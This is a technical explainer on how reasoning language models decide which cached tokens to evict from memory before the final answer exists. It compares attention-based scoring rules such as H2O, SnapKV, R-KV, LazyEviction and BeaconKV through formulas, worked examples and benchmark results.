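# Judging which reasoning tokens matter before the final answer exists

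## Why a reasoning token's value is known only later

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate working before its answer. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a typical format: the model puts its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The tokens between the question and the final answer are called the reasoning trace, and a step is a sentence-sized piece of that trace.

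Reasoning traces are much longer than the answers they lead to. OpenAI's developer guide gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per problem. These tokens take up space in the model's context window, even though the developer never sees them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students in which each answer is a single number.

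Some of those 23,000 tokens state a result that the answer repeats. Others belong to abandoned attempts or just connect sentences. Once the answer exists, researchers can measure how heavily it draws on each token, but a system that is short of memory has to choose which tokens to drop well before then.

### How a token reads earlier tokens

The model generates text one token at a time. From the question and everything it has written so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. Take a question $x$, reasoning tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$ and answer tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models*, split the probability of the whole output into a reasoning phase and an answer phase:

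$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}) \;\times\; \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(a_j \mid x, t, a_{<j})$$

Every answer token depends on the whole trace $t$. No reasoning token depends on the answer, which does not exist yet.

A token draws on earlier ones through attention, the mechanism on which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the Transformer, the architecture of most current language models. For each token the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token $t$ with the key of each token $j$ up to that point, and a function called softmax turns the comparisons into shares:

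$$\alpha(t,j) = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

$d$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the comparison scores from growing too large. The attention weight $\alpha(t,j)$ is the share of token $t$'s attention that goes to token $j$, and these shares sum to 1. The model multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, adds the results, and passes the sum on. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys, values and weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer.

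The sum in the denominator stops at $t$, which makes the attention causal, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The weights of one head form a table with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it can attend to. A row is complete as soon as the model has processed its token. A column keeps growing as long as the model generates tokens, and the entries from the answer are at the bottom.

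### The cache and its budget

To process a new token, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. These never change once the model has computed them, so it stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads per layer × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. For Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, this comes to 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes for each token. A sequence of 128,000 tokens then needs 42 GB, more than half the memory of an 80 GB accelerator chip. Small models face the same growth. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightKV*, put the cache of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B at 4.5 GB for one sequence of 32,000 tokens, and a server that handles many requests at once has to hold a separate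 cache for each.

One remedy is a budget, which caps the number of tokens in the cache. When the cache exceeds the budget, the system scores the cached tokens, keeps the highest-scoring ones and evicts the rest, permanently deleting their entries. *KV-Rescue* (2026) writes the set of kept tokens as $\text{TopB}(\{s_i\})$, the $B$ tokens with the largest scores $s_i$, and notes that later tokens cannot use a deleted entry unless the system recomputes it or fetches a copy from elsewhere.

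Most of the argument is over the score. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, set out the main candidates in one notation. A method called H2O uses accumulated attention, the total that a token has received from the tokens written so far:

$$s_i = \sum_{t'=i}^{t} \alpha(t', i)$$

Another, SnapKV, applies the same sum to the last few readers only. Both scores come entirely from rows that are already in the table.

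An alternative to eviction is to keep the whole cache but have the model read only part of it for each new token. A poor selection does no lasting harm, because the model can select again for the next token. But as Singh points out, this saves reading time without freeing memory. Limiting the cache's size requires deleting entries, and that decision can't be reversed.

Eviction decisions also start early and are made frequently. *AvoKV-E* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs its eviction procedure after every 128 generated tokens. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, which Wang and colleagues use for competition mathematics, a trace of 23,000 tokens would go through nearly 150 rounds of eviction before the answer began.

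### Answer attention

Guo, Chen and colleagues measure the value of a reasoning token by the attention that the answer pays to it. For a reasoning token $t_j$ and an answer of $m$ tokens, the answer attention is

$$I(t_j) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha(a_i, t_j)$$

In the table of weights, this is the sum of the last $m$ entries in the column of $t_j$. In one trace of more than 12,000 tokens, only 21.1% of the reasoning tokens received more than the average amount of attention. The question's tokens received heavy attention almost throughout, which is one reason several methods never evict them.

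Every term of the sum needs the query of an answer token. The model computes that query when it processes the token, which it cannot do before choosing the token, so none of the terms can be computed during the trace. The model could run ahead to the end and then come back, but it would have to write the answer with the full cache in memory. Even then, the second run might reach its answer by another route, because reasoning models usually pick their tokens partly at random.

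### An example with four tokens

An invented example shows how much past attention and answer attention can differ. It has a single attention head and a trace of four tokens, and it ignores the question's tokens. $t_1$ names the plan, $t_2$ is the number that solves the first half of the problem, and $t_3$ and $t_4$ belong to the second half. The budget is three tokens, so one must be evicted once $t_4$ is in the cache.

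| Reading token | to $t_1$ | to $t_2$ | to $t_3$ | to $t_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_2$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | – | – |
| $t_3$ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
| $t_4$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Accumulated attention, without self-attention | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $a_2$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Answer attention | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The accumulated attention of $t_1$ is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.8. For $t_2$ it is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and for $t_3$ it is 0.3. No later token has attended to $t_4$ yet, so a sensible rule keeps the newest token. Of the other three, $t_2$ has the lowest score, so the rule evicts it.

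If the system had kept every token, the two answer tokens would have given $t_2$ weights of 0.6 and 0.5. (The rest of each answer row goes to the answer tokens themselves.) The system dropped $t_2$, even though its answer attention of 1.1 is more than five times that of any other reasoning token.

Three other ways of scoring the tokens would also have evicted $t_2$. Dividing each total by the number of readers, to correct for older tokens having had more, gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Counting only the latest reader, $t_4$, gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. Including self-attention, as the H2O formula does, gives totals of 2.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The first three rows of the table are equally compatible with an answer that reads mostly $t_1$, in which case evicting $t_2$ would have been correct.

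The damage is also hard to notice when it happens. With $t_2$ gone, the softmax distributes $a_1$'s attention over the remaining tokens. If $a_1$'s query and the remaining keys are unchanged, $t_1$, $t_3$, $t_4$ and $a_1$ itself now get 0.25 each. The weights still sum to 1, and the model produces a next token as fluently as before, but from a mixture that no longer contains the number it needed.

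Yu and colleagues describe the general difficulty as the risk of confusing "not yet read" with "not useful". In traces on competition problems, they found cached entries that received little attention during an initial observation window but strong attention later. Like attention, an eviction rule must be causal, so it can use the keys, values and weights observed so far but not future queries. Researchers disagree about how often real traces behave like the invented one.

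### Future use and credit

A reasoning token can matter in two senses, and it can have either without the other. One is future use, which is whether the model still needs the token from the present point on. The other is credit, which is how much the chance of a correct answer rose because the token was written, counted over the token's whole history.

In a reasoning trace, step A might be "the legs are 3 and 4, so the square of the hypotenuse is 25", and step B "the hypotenuse is 5". Suppose the model derives B from A, then attends only to B when it writes the answer. A deserves credit for the answer, since the model might never have reached B without it. Once B is in the cache, however, the system can drop A, because the model computed B's keys and values while A was still there, and deleting A does not change them.

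In *Efficient Long-Decoding Inference with Reasoning-Aware Attention Sparsity*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. The model calculated the distance, 3, and the angle, π/2, then wrote them as a pair. The final answer attended only to the pair. Hu and colleagues compare such tokens to lemmas in a mathematical proof, which later steps use for a while and then no longer need.

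A mistake can show the opposite pattern. If the model wrongly writes "the hypotenuse is 6" and the answer copies it, that step has high future use but negative credit. Deleting it might improve the answer, but a rule meant to preserve what the model would have done with its full memory should keep it.

Answer attention is closer to future use than to credit, but it captures only the use made while the model writes the answer. A token halfway through a trace may be indispensable to the next thousand reasoning tokens yet get almost no attention from the answer. It can also affect the answer indirectly, when a later step attends to the token and the answer attends to that step. For this reason, Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, define a token's importance by its effect on future computation, both directly and through paths of several attention steps.

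Dong and colleagues built a fuller measure of future use, which they call Golden Eviction. They take a finished trace and divide its tokens into blocks. At each round of eviction, they find the highest average attention each cached entry will receive from any later block, and delete the entries with the lowest values. No working system could do this, but it gives an idea of how much hindsight helps. With a budget of 1,024 tokens and eviction every 256 tokens, Golden Eviction raised Qwen3-4B's prediction error on sampled traces by 7% over the full-cache level, while three rules that rely on past attention raised it by 27% to 41%. These figures measure how well the model predicts existing text, and a gap in prediction error need not mean an equal gap in correct answers.

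Measuring credit takes an experiment. *InT* (2026) describes credit assignment as the problem of determining how individual intermediate steps contribute to the final outcome. Zhang states it as a contrast between two branches that start from the same state:

credit = expected reward after writing the actual token − expected reward after writing a substitute

A token's credit depends, by definition, on the choice of substitute and on how the model continues afterwards.

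In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment on whole sentences. They had the model continue 100 times from just after a given sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, then compared the distributions of final answers. Their traces averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in one trace this way takes about 14,000 continuations. The comparison measures influence, meaning any shift in the answers, whether towards the right one or away from it. Credit is the special case that counts only correct answers. The comparison captures a sentence's total effect, including any effect through later sentences. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to a sentence and observed what changed later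 in the trace. In the chain above, step A has a large total effect on the answer but almost no direct effect.

In *EPIKV*, Kolawole and Smith (2026) slid a 32-token window along finished traces that had ended in a correct answer, overwrote the tokens inside it with filler, and had the model write the answer again. If the answer changed, they labelled the window important. By this test, step A is dispensable as long as the model can still read B. That is the right result for eviction just before the answer, but the wrong one for assigning credit. The test does not cover tokens the model needed to finish the trace, because the trace is already complete when the tokens are overwritten.

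### What has to be decided early

A system has to evict tokens during generation, because its memory is full while the answer may still be thousands of tokens away. The choice should depend on which tokens will be used later, but the only evidence comes from the part of the trace that the model has already written.

Decisions about which tokens deserve credit can mostly wait until the answer exists. In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete traces with their answers, a checker marks the answers, and the training program adjusts the model only after that. Guo, Yang and colleagues based their reward only on whether the final answer was correct. The algorithm they used, GRPO, treats every token of a trace as equally responsible for that result, a simplification that Zhang calls crude. Finer distinctions can be made by examining the whole trace before the adjustment, as *How Does Reasoning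 Flow?* (2026) does with attention. Researchers who study a finished trace to find out how a model reached its conclusion can take as long as they need.

For the decisions that cannot wait, researchers hold five main views on how much the system can know in time:

- Past attention is a good guide, because the tokens that have drawn the most attention so far tend to go on drawing it.
- Importance returns after a gap, a pattern that *LazyEviction* (2025) reports for most tokens in reasoning traces, so a rule has to allow for tokens that have gone quiet.
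- A model registers a step's importance as it writes it, in a change of its internal activations that Kolawole and Smith read off without consulting the attention weights.
- A small predictor can learn from finished traces, as Guo, Chen and colleagues propose, and then estimate the answer attention of each new token as it appears.
- Ranking the reasoning tokens hardly matters, since Wang and colleagues kept the question, evicted the rest at random and did about as well as the best scoring rule.

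## The view that past attention is a good guide

This view is older than reasoning models. *Scissorhands* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2023) based it on attention patterns in OPT, a family of open language models from Meta. In one passage of web text, the tokens at positions 178, 228 and 278 all attended heavily to the same few earlier positions, including 27, 63 and 98. From such patterns, the paper proposed the "persistence of importance" hypothesis, that only tokens that had a substantial influence at an earlier step will have a significant influence at a later one. If this is true, a system can predict which tokens it can safely delete.

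### Testing persistence on OPT

To test the hypothesis, Liu, Liao and colleagues cut texts in half. They called a token pivotal for a reader at position $t$ if its attention weight exceeded $1/t$, which is what every token would get if the reader spread its attention evenly. Let $S_{\text{early}}$ be the first-half tokens that were pivotal for at least one reader in the first half, and $S_{\text{late}}$ the first-half tokens that were pivotal for at least one reader in the second half. Then

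$$\text{persistence ratio} = \frac{|S_{\text{early}} \cap S_{\text{late}}|}{|S_{\text{late}}|}$$

The ratio was above 95% in most layers of the model and lower in the last ones. A high ratio would be uninformative if every token were pivotal for some later token, but $S_{\text{early}}$ was much smaller than the first half of the text. An OPT model with random weights showed no repeating pattern, so the pattern comes from training. A proof for a simplified one-layer model also shows that persistence should occur under certain assumptions. The input to each step resembles a mixture of the tokens attended to in the previous step, so the model tends to attend to those tokens again.

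The persistence ratio tests a weaker claim than eviction needs. Suppose a token receives attention early, is ignored for the next several hundred steps, and receives attention again in the second half of the sequence. The ratio counts this as a success. It is therefore good evidence that a token that has never received attention won't receive it later, but little evidence about whether a token that has stopped receiving attention will receive it again. The *Scissorhands* eviction rule depends on predicting both cases, because it counts how often each cached token's attention weight fell below average over the last 400 steps and drops the tokens with the highest counts, except the ten newest.

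With this rule, Liu, Liao and colleagues shrank the cache of OPT-66B, the largest model they tried, by up to five times without losing accuracy on two benchmarks, Winogrande and MathQA. Prediction of ordinary text was more sensitive to shrinking the cache, and the smaller models kept their full quality only down to about half of the cache. All the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the models never had to write out long reasoning.

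### H2O and the advantage of age

*H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) scores each token by its accumulated attention and calls the highest-scoring tokens heavy hitters. Once the cache is full, the system evicts the lowest-scoring token each time a new one arrives, but it reserves part of the cache for the most recent tokens, whatever their score. A small set of tokens collected most of the attention, and accuracy collapsed when the researchers masked that set.

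Their best argument for past attention was a comparison with hindsight. With a cache of 20% of the normal size, a version of the rule that also used the attention of future tokens did no better than the version that used only past attention. On reasoning traces, however, the Golden Eviction experiment of Dong and colleagues found a large gap between hindsight and past attention.

A running total also favours old tokens, which have had more readers. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AhaKV*, proved this for the case where attention carries no information at all, so that every token in a row of the attention table has the same expected weight. The expected scores of two neighbouring tokens then differ by

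$$E(s_{j+1} - s_j) = -E(\alpha(j,j)) < 0$$

because token $j$ has one more reader than token $j+1$, namely itself. In a text of 1,000 tokens with perfectly even attention, the first token would score about 7.5, token 500 about 0.69 and token 900 about 0.11. Dividing by the number of readers corrects only part of this, since the earliest readers had fewer tokens to share their attention among. In a real sequence of 3,600 tokens, Gu and colleagues found that H2O mostly evicted tokens from beyond position 1,500. That is awkward for a reasoning trace, where the current state of the problem is usually near the end.

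### SnapKV and the last few readers

The obvious remedy is to give every token the same number of readers. SnapKV, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), counts only the attention from the last $w$ queries:

$$s_i^{\text{SnapKV}} = \sum_{t'=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha(t', i)$$

It ranks tokens separately for each attention head and also keeps the neighbours of high-scoring tokens. Without the neighbours, as Li and colleagues point out, a model might retain the country code of a phone number and make up the rest.

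The method was designed to compress a long prompt once, before the model starts to write. In conversations with prompts of more than 3,000 tokens, the last 128 tokens of the prompt attended to largely the same parts of it as the response did, and the overlap stayed high over 512 generated tokens. Different questions about the same document made different parts of it important. This is a reason to prefer attention from recent tokens to a running total, since recent attention reflects what the model is doing now. It also suggests a weakness in long reasoning, because when the model turns to another part of the problem, the last $w$ tokens still come from work on the previous part.

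A short window favours tokens close to the current position, which is often right. *Less Is More* (2025) reports that the newest tokens receive high attention in all heads throughout a reasoning trace, and that their share of the important tokens stays roughly constant as the trace grows. In *LongFlow*, Su, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the shortest window, $w = 1$, scoring tokens from the current query alone. They report minimal loss of accuracy after removing 80% of the cache.

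### R-KV and repeated text

Reasoning models repeat themselves, and repeated passages attend strongly to one another. *R-KV* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a word problem about a class of 30 students. The model worked out that three were leaving early, then rechecked this in 13 reflections. SnapKV filled much of its cache with copies of the same conclusion.

R-KV therefore combines recent attention with a penalty for near-duplicates. Its importance score $I_i$ is the average attention from the last eight tokens, smoothed over neighbouring positions. For the penalty, the system measures how similar the key vector of token $i$ is to the other $n$ cached keys, using the cosine of the angle between them:

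$$\bar{S}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(k_i, k_j)$$

A softmax over all tokens turns these averages into redundancy scores $R_i$, and the final score is

$$Z_i = \lambda I_i - (1 - \lambda) R_i, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Attention begins to dominate the ranking even at a $\lambda$ of only 0.1, because a few attention scores are very large while the redundancy scores are close together. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this mixture of the two scores did better than either alone.

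The penalty can also introduce bias by treating two steps as redundant when their keys are similar but an important digit differs. This can happen when a model corrects an earlier calculation. R-KV reduces the risk by exempting the most recent of the similar tokens from the penalty, which favours the later version.

### A comparison on reasoning models

*Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest support for using past attention on reasoning traces. It tested four reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of them trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and an ordinary Llama model. The eight benchmarks covered mathematics, logic, reading comprehension and common sense. Cache budgets ranged from 128 to 512 tokens, and outputs were capped at 2,048. Because SnapKV compresses only the prompt, the paper introduced a variant, SnapKV-D, that repeats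 the selection every 128 generated tokens, based on attention from the latest 128.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones, and KNorm keeps the tokens with the shortest key vectors.

| Method | GSM8K, budget 128 | GSM8K, budget 512 | MATH-500, budget 128 | MATH-500, budget 512 |
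|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 70 | 70 | 46 | 46 |
| SnapKV-D | 72 | 72 | 42 | 41 |
| H2O | 37 | 61 | 20 | 36 |
| StreamingLLM | 6 | 56 | 3 | 29 |
| R-KV | 5 | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| KNorm | 0 | 28 | 0 | 6 |

SnapKV-D came first and H2O generally second on the reasoning models, while no method led consistently on the ordinary Llama model. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues attribute this to how often reasoning traces return to the key terms of the problem, such as names and quantities. These critical tokens therefore draw high attention throughout decoding, so a rule that selects tokens by attention will keep them.

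Their own count of critical tokens supports this only weakly. At a budget of 128 on GSM8K, the final cache of the model in the table contained 68.11% of the critical tokens under SnapKV-D, R-KV and KNorm alike, but R-KV and KNorm got only 5% and 0% of the answers right. Their comparison of each head's attention before and after eviction supports it better. SnapKV-D changed attention least, followed by H2O, StreamingLLM and KNorm, and accuracy fell in the same order.

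SnapKV-D's scores are also strangely flat. If it always keeps its 128 most recent tokens, as the original SnapKV keeps its window, a budget of 128 leaves no room for older tokens. In that case, its score at that budget should be close to StreamingLLM's 6% rather than the full cache's 70%.

The ranking differs in other experiments. Using the same Llama-based model, Cai, Xiao and colleagues found that R-KV beat a decoding version of SnapKV and, with 1,024 cached tokens, matched the full cache on MATH-500. They allowed outputs of up to 16,384 tokens and sampled 64 answers per question, whereas Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues always took the most probable next token. Cai, Xiao and colleagues avoided doing that because it made results on long outputs unstable. Wang and colleagues' work on random eviction suggests that how each method treats the question's tokens can also matter.

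H2O loses its advantage on longer traces. In *AbridgeKV*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a four-billion-parameter model write up to about 32,000 tokens on 60 competition problems. With the full cache, it solved 29.8%. With a quarter of the cache, it solved 22.7% when it kept the first and most recent tokens, 18.1% when it kept a random selection, and only 10.0% with H2O. H2O's bias towards old tokens may well be the reason, since it can build up much further over 32,000 tokens than over 2,048. Together, these results suggest that recent attention is a safer guide than accumulated attention, but the SnapKV-D scores close to those of the full cache come from short traces.

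### Longer outputs

Accuracy alone also understates the harm from eviction, because eviction can make outputs longer. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache*, ran R-KV on MATH-500 at a 25% compression rate, which keeps a quarter of the cache. The average output grew from 3,269 to 4,538 tokens (38.8%) for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 4,410 to 7,892 (79.0%) for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. At that rate, 399 of the 500 problems produced longer outputs than with the full cache, so a few runaway cases do not account for the increase.

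The Qwen-based model's accuracy rose slightly, from 87.8% with the full cache to 89.0%, so comparing accuracy alone would have shown no harm. The Llama-based model's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 61.0%, even though it wrote much more. SnapKV also lengthened the outputs, by 22% and 72%, and its accuracy fell to 76.0% and 59.6%. Across six benchmarks, R-KV answered only 1.15 and 1.09 times as fast as the full cache, so most of the expected gain in speed was lost.

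Cai, Yang and colleagues saw the same effect on 446 harder problems. With R-KV, the model wrote 40% to 69% more tokens than it did without compression, depending on the budget. At a budget of 4,096, accuracy was only 1.2 percentage points below the full cache, but 32% of attempts reached the length limit, compared with 3% for the full cache. They attribute this to the model not being trained to work with missing entries, and to reasoning traces reusing intermediate results at moments that past attention does not predict. If the model has lost a result, it may have to derive it again. An eviction error can therefore lengthen the trace without changing the answer, so a test that reports only accuracy will not detect it.

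### What the view predicts

Eviction is safe under any of these scores only if a token that has received little attention from later tokens over a long stretch stays unimportant for the rest of the trace. That stretch is 400 tokens in *Scissorhands*, 128 in SnapKV-D and eight in R-KV. Even 400 tokens is less than 2% of a 23,000-token trace.

The most direct support comes from Hu and colleagues, who inspected the attention maps of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by hand on 100 MATH-500 problems. More than 70% of the maps showed attention mainly to the first and the most recent tokens. Another 20% to 25% contained tokens that received strong attention for a while and then permanently lost it, like the intermediate results in their polar-coordinates example. Only 1% to 2% contained tokens that regained attention after more than 128 steps with little of it, and those tokens were typically in the question.

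Their eviction rule therefore gives a token a new timestamp whenever that token receives enough attention, evicts the tokens with the oldest timestamps, and never evicts the question. On this evidence, protecting the question would handle nearly all the exceptions. However, *LazyEviction* reports that most tokens in a reasoning trace regain attention after a gap.

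## The view that importance returns after a gap

A reasoning model may write down an intermediate result, work on something else, and read the result again a hundred tokens later. The result scores low during the gap, so a rule that deletes low-scoring tokens can remove it shortly before the model reads it again. *LazyEviction*, first released in 2025 and revised for the ACL conference in 2026, reports such returns for almost every token, whereas Hu and colleagues found them rare. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a gap.

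### Measuring the gaps

Like the rule of Hu and colleagues, LazyEviction resets a cached token's timestamp, TS, to the current step whenever the token's attention weight reaches a small threshold α. It also stores the longest interval so far between two successive timestamps, the maximum recurrence interval (MRI):

$$\text{MRI}_t = \max\{\text{MRI}_{t-1},\; \text{TS}_t - \text{TS}_{t-1}\}$$

A new token starts with an MRI of 0. If it receives enough attention at every step, its MRI is 1, and a single skipped step raises it to 2.

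The 2025 version of *LazyEviction* reports recurrence in more than 80% of the attention maps from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Across several reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500, more than 90% of tokens had an MRI above 1. The 2026 version raises that figure to 95%. In one trace, while solving for $x$ when half of $3x - 9$ equals $x + 37$, the model went back to the conditions in the question and to equations it had derived.

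A token read at steps 10 and 12 already has an MRI above 1, so the distribution of longer intervals is more informative. On GSM8K, more than 60% of tokens had an MRI of at least 5. For a Qwen-based model on MATH-500, with outputs of up to 8,000 tokens, 80% of tokens had an MRI below 175. For the Llama-based model, 80% of tokens had an MRI below about 25 on GSM8K and 52 on MATH-500. A rule that scores tokens by the last 128 readers, as SnapKV-D does, would cover most of these gaps, but it could give too low a score to the minority of tokens with much longer ones.

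The threshold, α, is also low, at 0.0001 for the Qwen-based model. If attention were spread evenly over 3,000 tokens, each would get about 0.00033, so a token can count as important with less than a third of an even share. *Scissorhands* required more than an even share, and Hu and colleagues looked for visibly strong attention. The 95% figure therefore shows that attention fluctuates, but not that nearly every token has an important second use.

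The gaps seem to be longer in reasoning than in other text. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed ordinary web text, recurring tokens had MRIs below 10, and LazyEviction did about as well as rules based on accumulated attention. This may partly explain why persistence looked so strong in the early tests on OPT.

Attention heads also differ in how long they keep using a token. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) ran Qwen3-4B with a full cache on 100 mathematical texts of up to 16,384 tokens and checked whether any query at least $L$ tokens after a given token still selected it. At $L = 4{,}096$, most tokens were never selected again in one representative head, even when the selection covered 99% of the attention. The average over all heads did not show such a loss, so a token that one head has stopped selecting can still be selected by another.

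### How LazyEviction scores a token

LazyEviction treats a token's longest past gap as a guide to how long it may stay quiet in future. In the 2025 version, the score at step $t$ is

$$I_t = \exp\left(-\frac{t - \text{TS}}{\text{MRI}}\right) + \frac{1}{\text{MRI}}$$

The first term falls as the current gap grows relative to the longest earlier one. The second is higher for tokens that have recurred at short intervals. A token that has never drawn renewed attention has an MRI of 0 and scores 0. The 2026 version uses S-shaped functions of the same two quantities, but restoring either original function changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

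The system evicts tokens once every $W$ steps. It keeps the newest $W$ tokens whatever their scores, then fills the other $B - W$ places in the budget with the highest-scoring older tokens. This leaves time to observe whether the model reads each token again, and the system sorts the scores only once per window. The researchers set $W$ at the 80th percentile of the MRI distribution, which they estimate from a small sample of problems.

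In an invented example, the model writes a token at step 100 that states a perimeter. The token's attention weight reaches the threshold at steps 101, 103, 143 and 230. With $W = 50$, the token is first considered for eviction at step 150.

| Eviction step | Last timestamp | Steps since then | MRI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 143 | 7 | 40 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 143 | 57 | 40 | 0.27 |
| 250 | 230 | 20 | 87 | 0.81 |
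| 300 | 230 | 70 | 87 | 0.46 |

The token is most at risk of eviction at step 200. It has had almost no attention for 57 steps, so R-KV's importance score, which averages attention from the last eight tokens, would be close to zero. LazyEviction still gives it 0.27 because it has regained attention after a 40-step gap before. If that score is high enough to keep the token, its return at step 230 raises the MRI to 87, and the rule then tolerates longer gaps. The token therefore scores higher at step 300 than at step 200, even though it has gone longer without attention.

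The second term doesn't shrink with time. Oddly, this means a token read at steps 101 and 103 and never again keeps a score of 0.5, which is higher than the perimeter token's score at step 200. The second term also contributes little. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points on the two models tested, while removing the first term lowered it by 4.0 and 5.6.

### LazyEviction's results

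The 2026 version tests four reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with the share of the full cache in brackets. GPQA Diamond contains multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. RaaS is Hu and colleagues' timestamp rule, and TOVA keeps the tokens that get the most attention from the current query.

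| Method | GSM8K (50%) | MATH-500 (50%) | AIME (30%) | GPQA Diamond (50%) | LiveCodeBench (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 89.9 | 86.0 | 46.7 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| LazyEviction | 88.4 | 85.4 | 43.3 | 54.6 | 51.7 |
| R-KV | 88.3 | 83.6 | 43.3 | 41.2 | 46.6 |
| RaaS | 85.4 | 82.4 | 36.7 | 45.4 | 39.7 |
| H2O | 87.0 | 80.4 | 33.3 | 42.1 | 50.0 |
| TOVA | 80.5 | 74.8 | 36.7 | 44.3 | 29.3 |

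In mathematics, R-KV is close behind, and on GSM8K it was marginally ahead with the other two Qwen-series models, Qwen3-4B and QwQ-32B. The difference is clearest on the science questions. The researchers say this is because R-KV depends on repeated text, which is less common outside mathematics. The AIME scores are based on only 30 problems and the LiveCodeBench scores on only 58, so one AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

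To separate the benefit of tracking intervals from that of simply waiting, the researchers gave three other rules the same 25-step delay and tested them on GSM8K with the Llama-based model. The delay raised H2O from 77.2% to 78.9%, TOVA from 72.3% to 76.1%, and RaaS from 78.0% to 78.9%. LazyEviction scored 80.1%. Waiting alone therefore accounted for about half of LazyEviction's lead over each rule, and interval tracking added 1.1 points over the best delayed rules, or about 15 of the 1,319 problems.

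### Past queries as stand-ins for future ones

LazyEviction tracks the tokens that the model reads, while *BeaconKV* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the queries. Most queries are local and attend to nearby text, but a few are global and attend to much earlier text. *BeaconKV* calls the tokens with global queries "thought revisiting tokens".

They classify a query by its average distance from the 150 output tokens it attends to most, and call it global if that average exceeds 200. The average includes only output tokens, so it measures returns to the model's own reasoning and not to the question, where Hu and colleagues found most of their exceptions.

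The main example is a problem about a walker who stops at a coffee shop. In one head of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, tokens 1066 to 1092 attend mostly to text from about position 900 onwards, except for tokens 1068 and 1090, which attend to positions between about 100 and 450, where the trace sets out the constraints and a plan. A rule that scored the cache based on tokens 1069 to 1089 would give the plan a low score and discard it, so it would no longer be available to token 1090.

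The definition probably overstates how common such returns are. A query at position 600 whose top 150 positions were spread evenly over the trace would have an average distance of about 300, so it would count as global even if it wasn't returning to anything in particular. The definition also ranks positions without regard to how much attention each one gets.

Kim and colleagues found that global queries fall into a few groups, which makes them easier to anticipate than if each were different. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key through angles that grow with the position. Before this rotation, the queries of tokens 1068 and 1090 were unlike those of their neighbours but very similar to each other. A system that had saved the first query could have used it to predict which tokens the second would attend to.

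BeaconKV therefore saves a small, varied set of past queries, which it calls beacons. It starts with the query least similar to the rest on average, then repeatedly adds the one least similar to any already chosen. Each head collects up to 32 queries before cutting the set back to 16, so the system never stores the full query history. At eviction, BeaconKV rotates the 16 beacons to the current position, as if they had been computed there, and combines them with the 16 most recent queries. It scores each cached token by the highest attention weight the token gets from any of these queries, because an average would give a low score to a token that only one beacon attends to strongly.

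The most informative test varies the mix of queries while keeping the total at 32. It runs Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 with a budget of 2,048 tokens. The row without beacons is RPC, an existing method that scores tokens by recent attention.

| Recent queries | Beacons | Correct answers (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 51.3 | 4,127 |
| 31 | 1 | 55.6 | 4,192 |
| 16 | 16 | 64.6 | 4,356 |
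| 4 | 28 | 66.5 | 5,625 |
| 1 | 31 | 63.5 | 10,871 |

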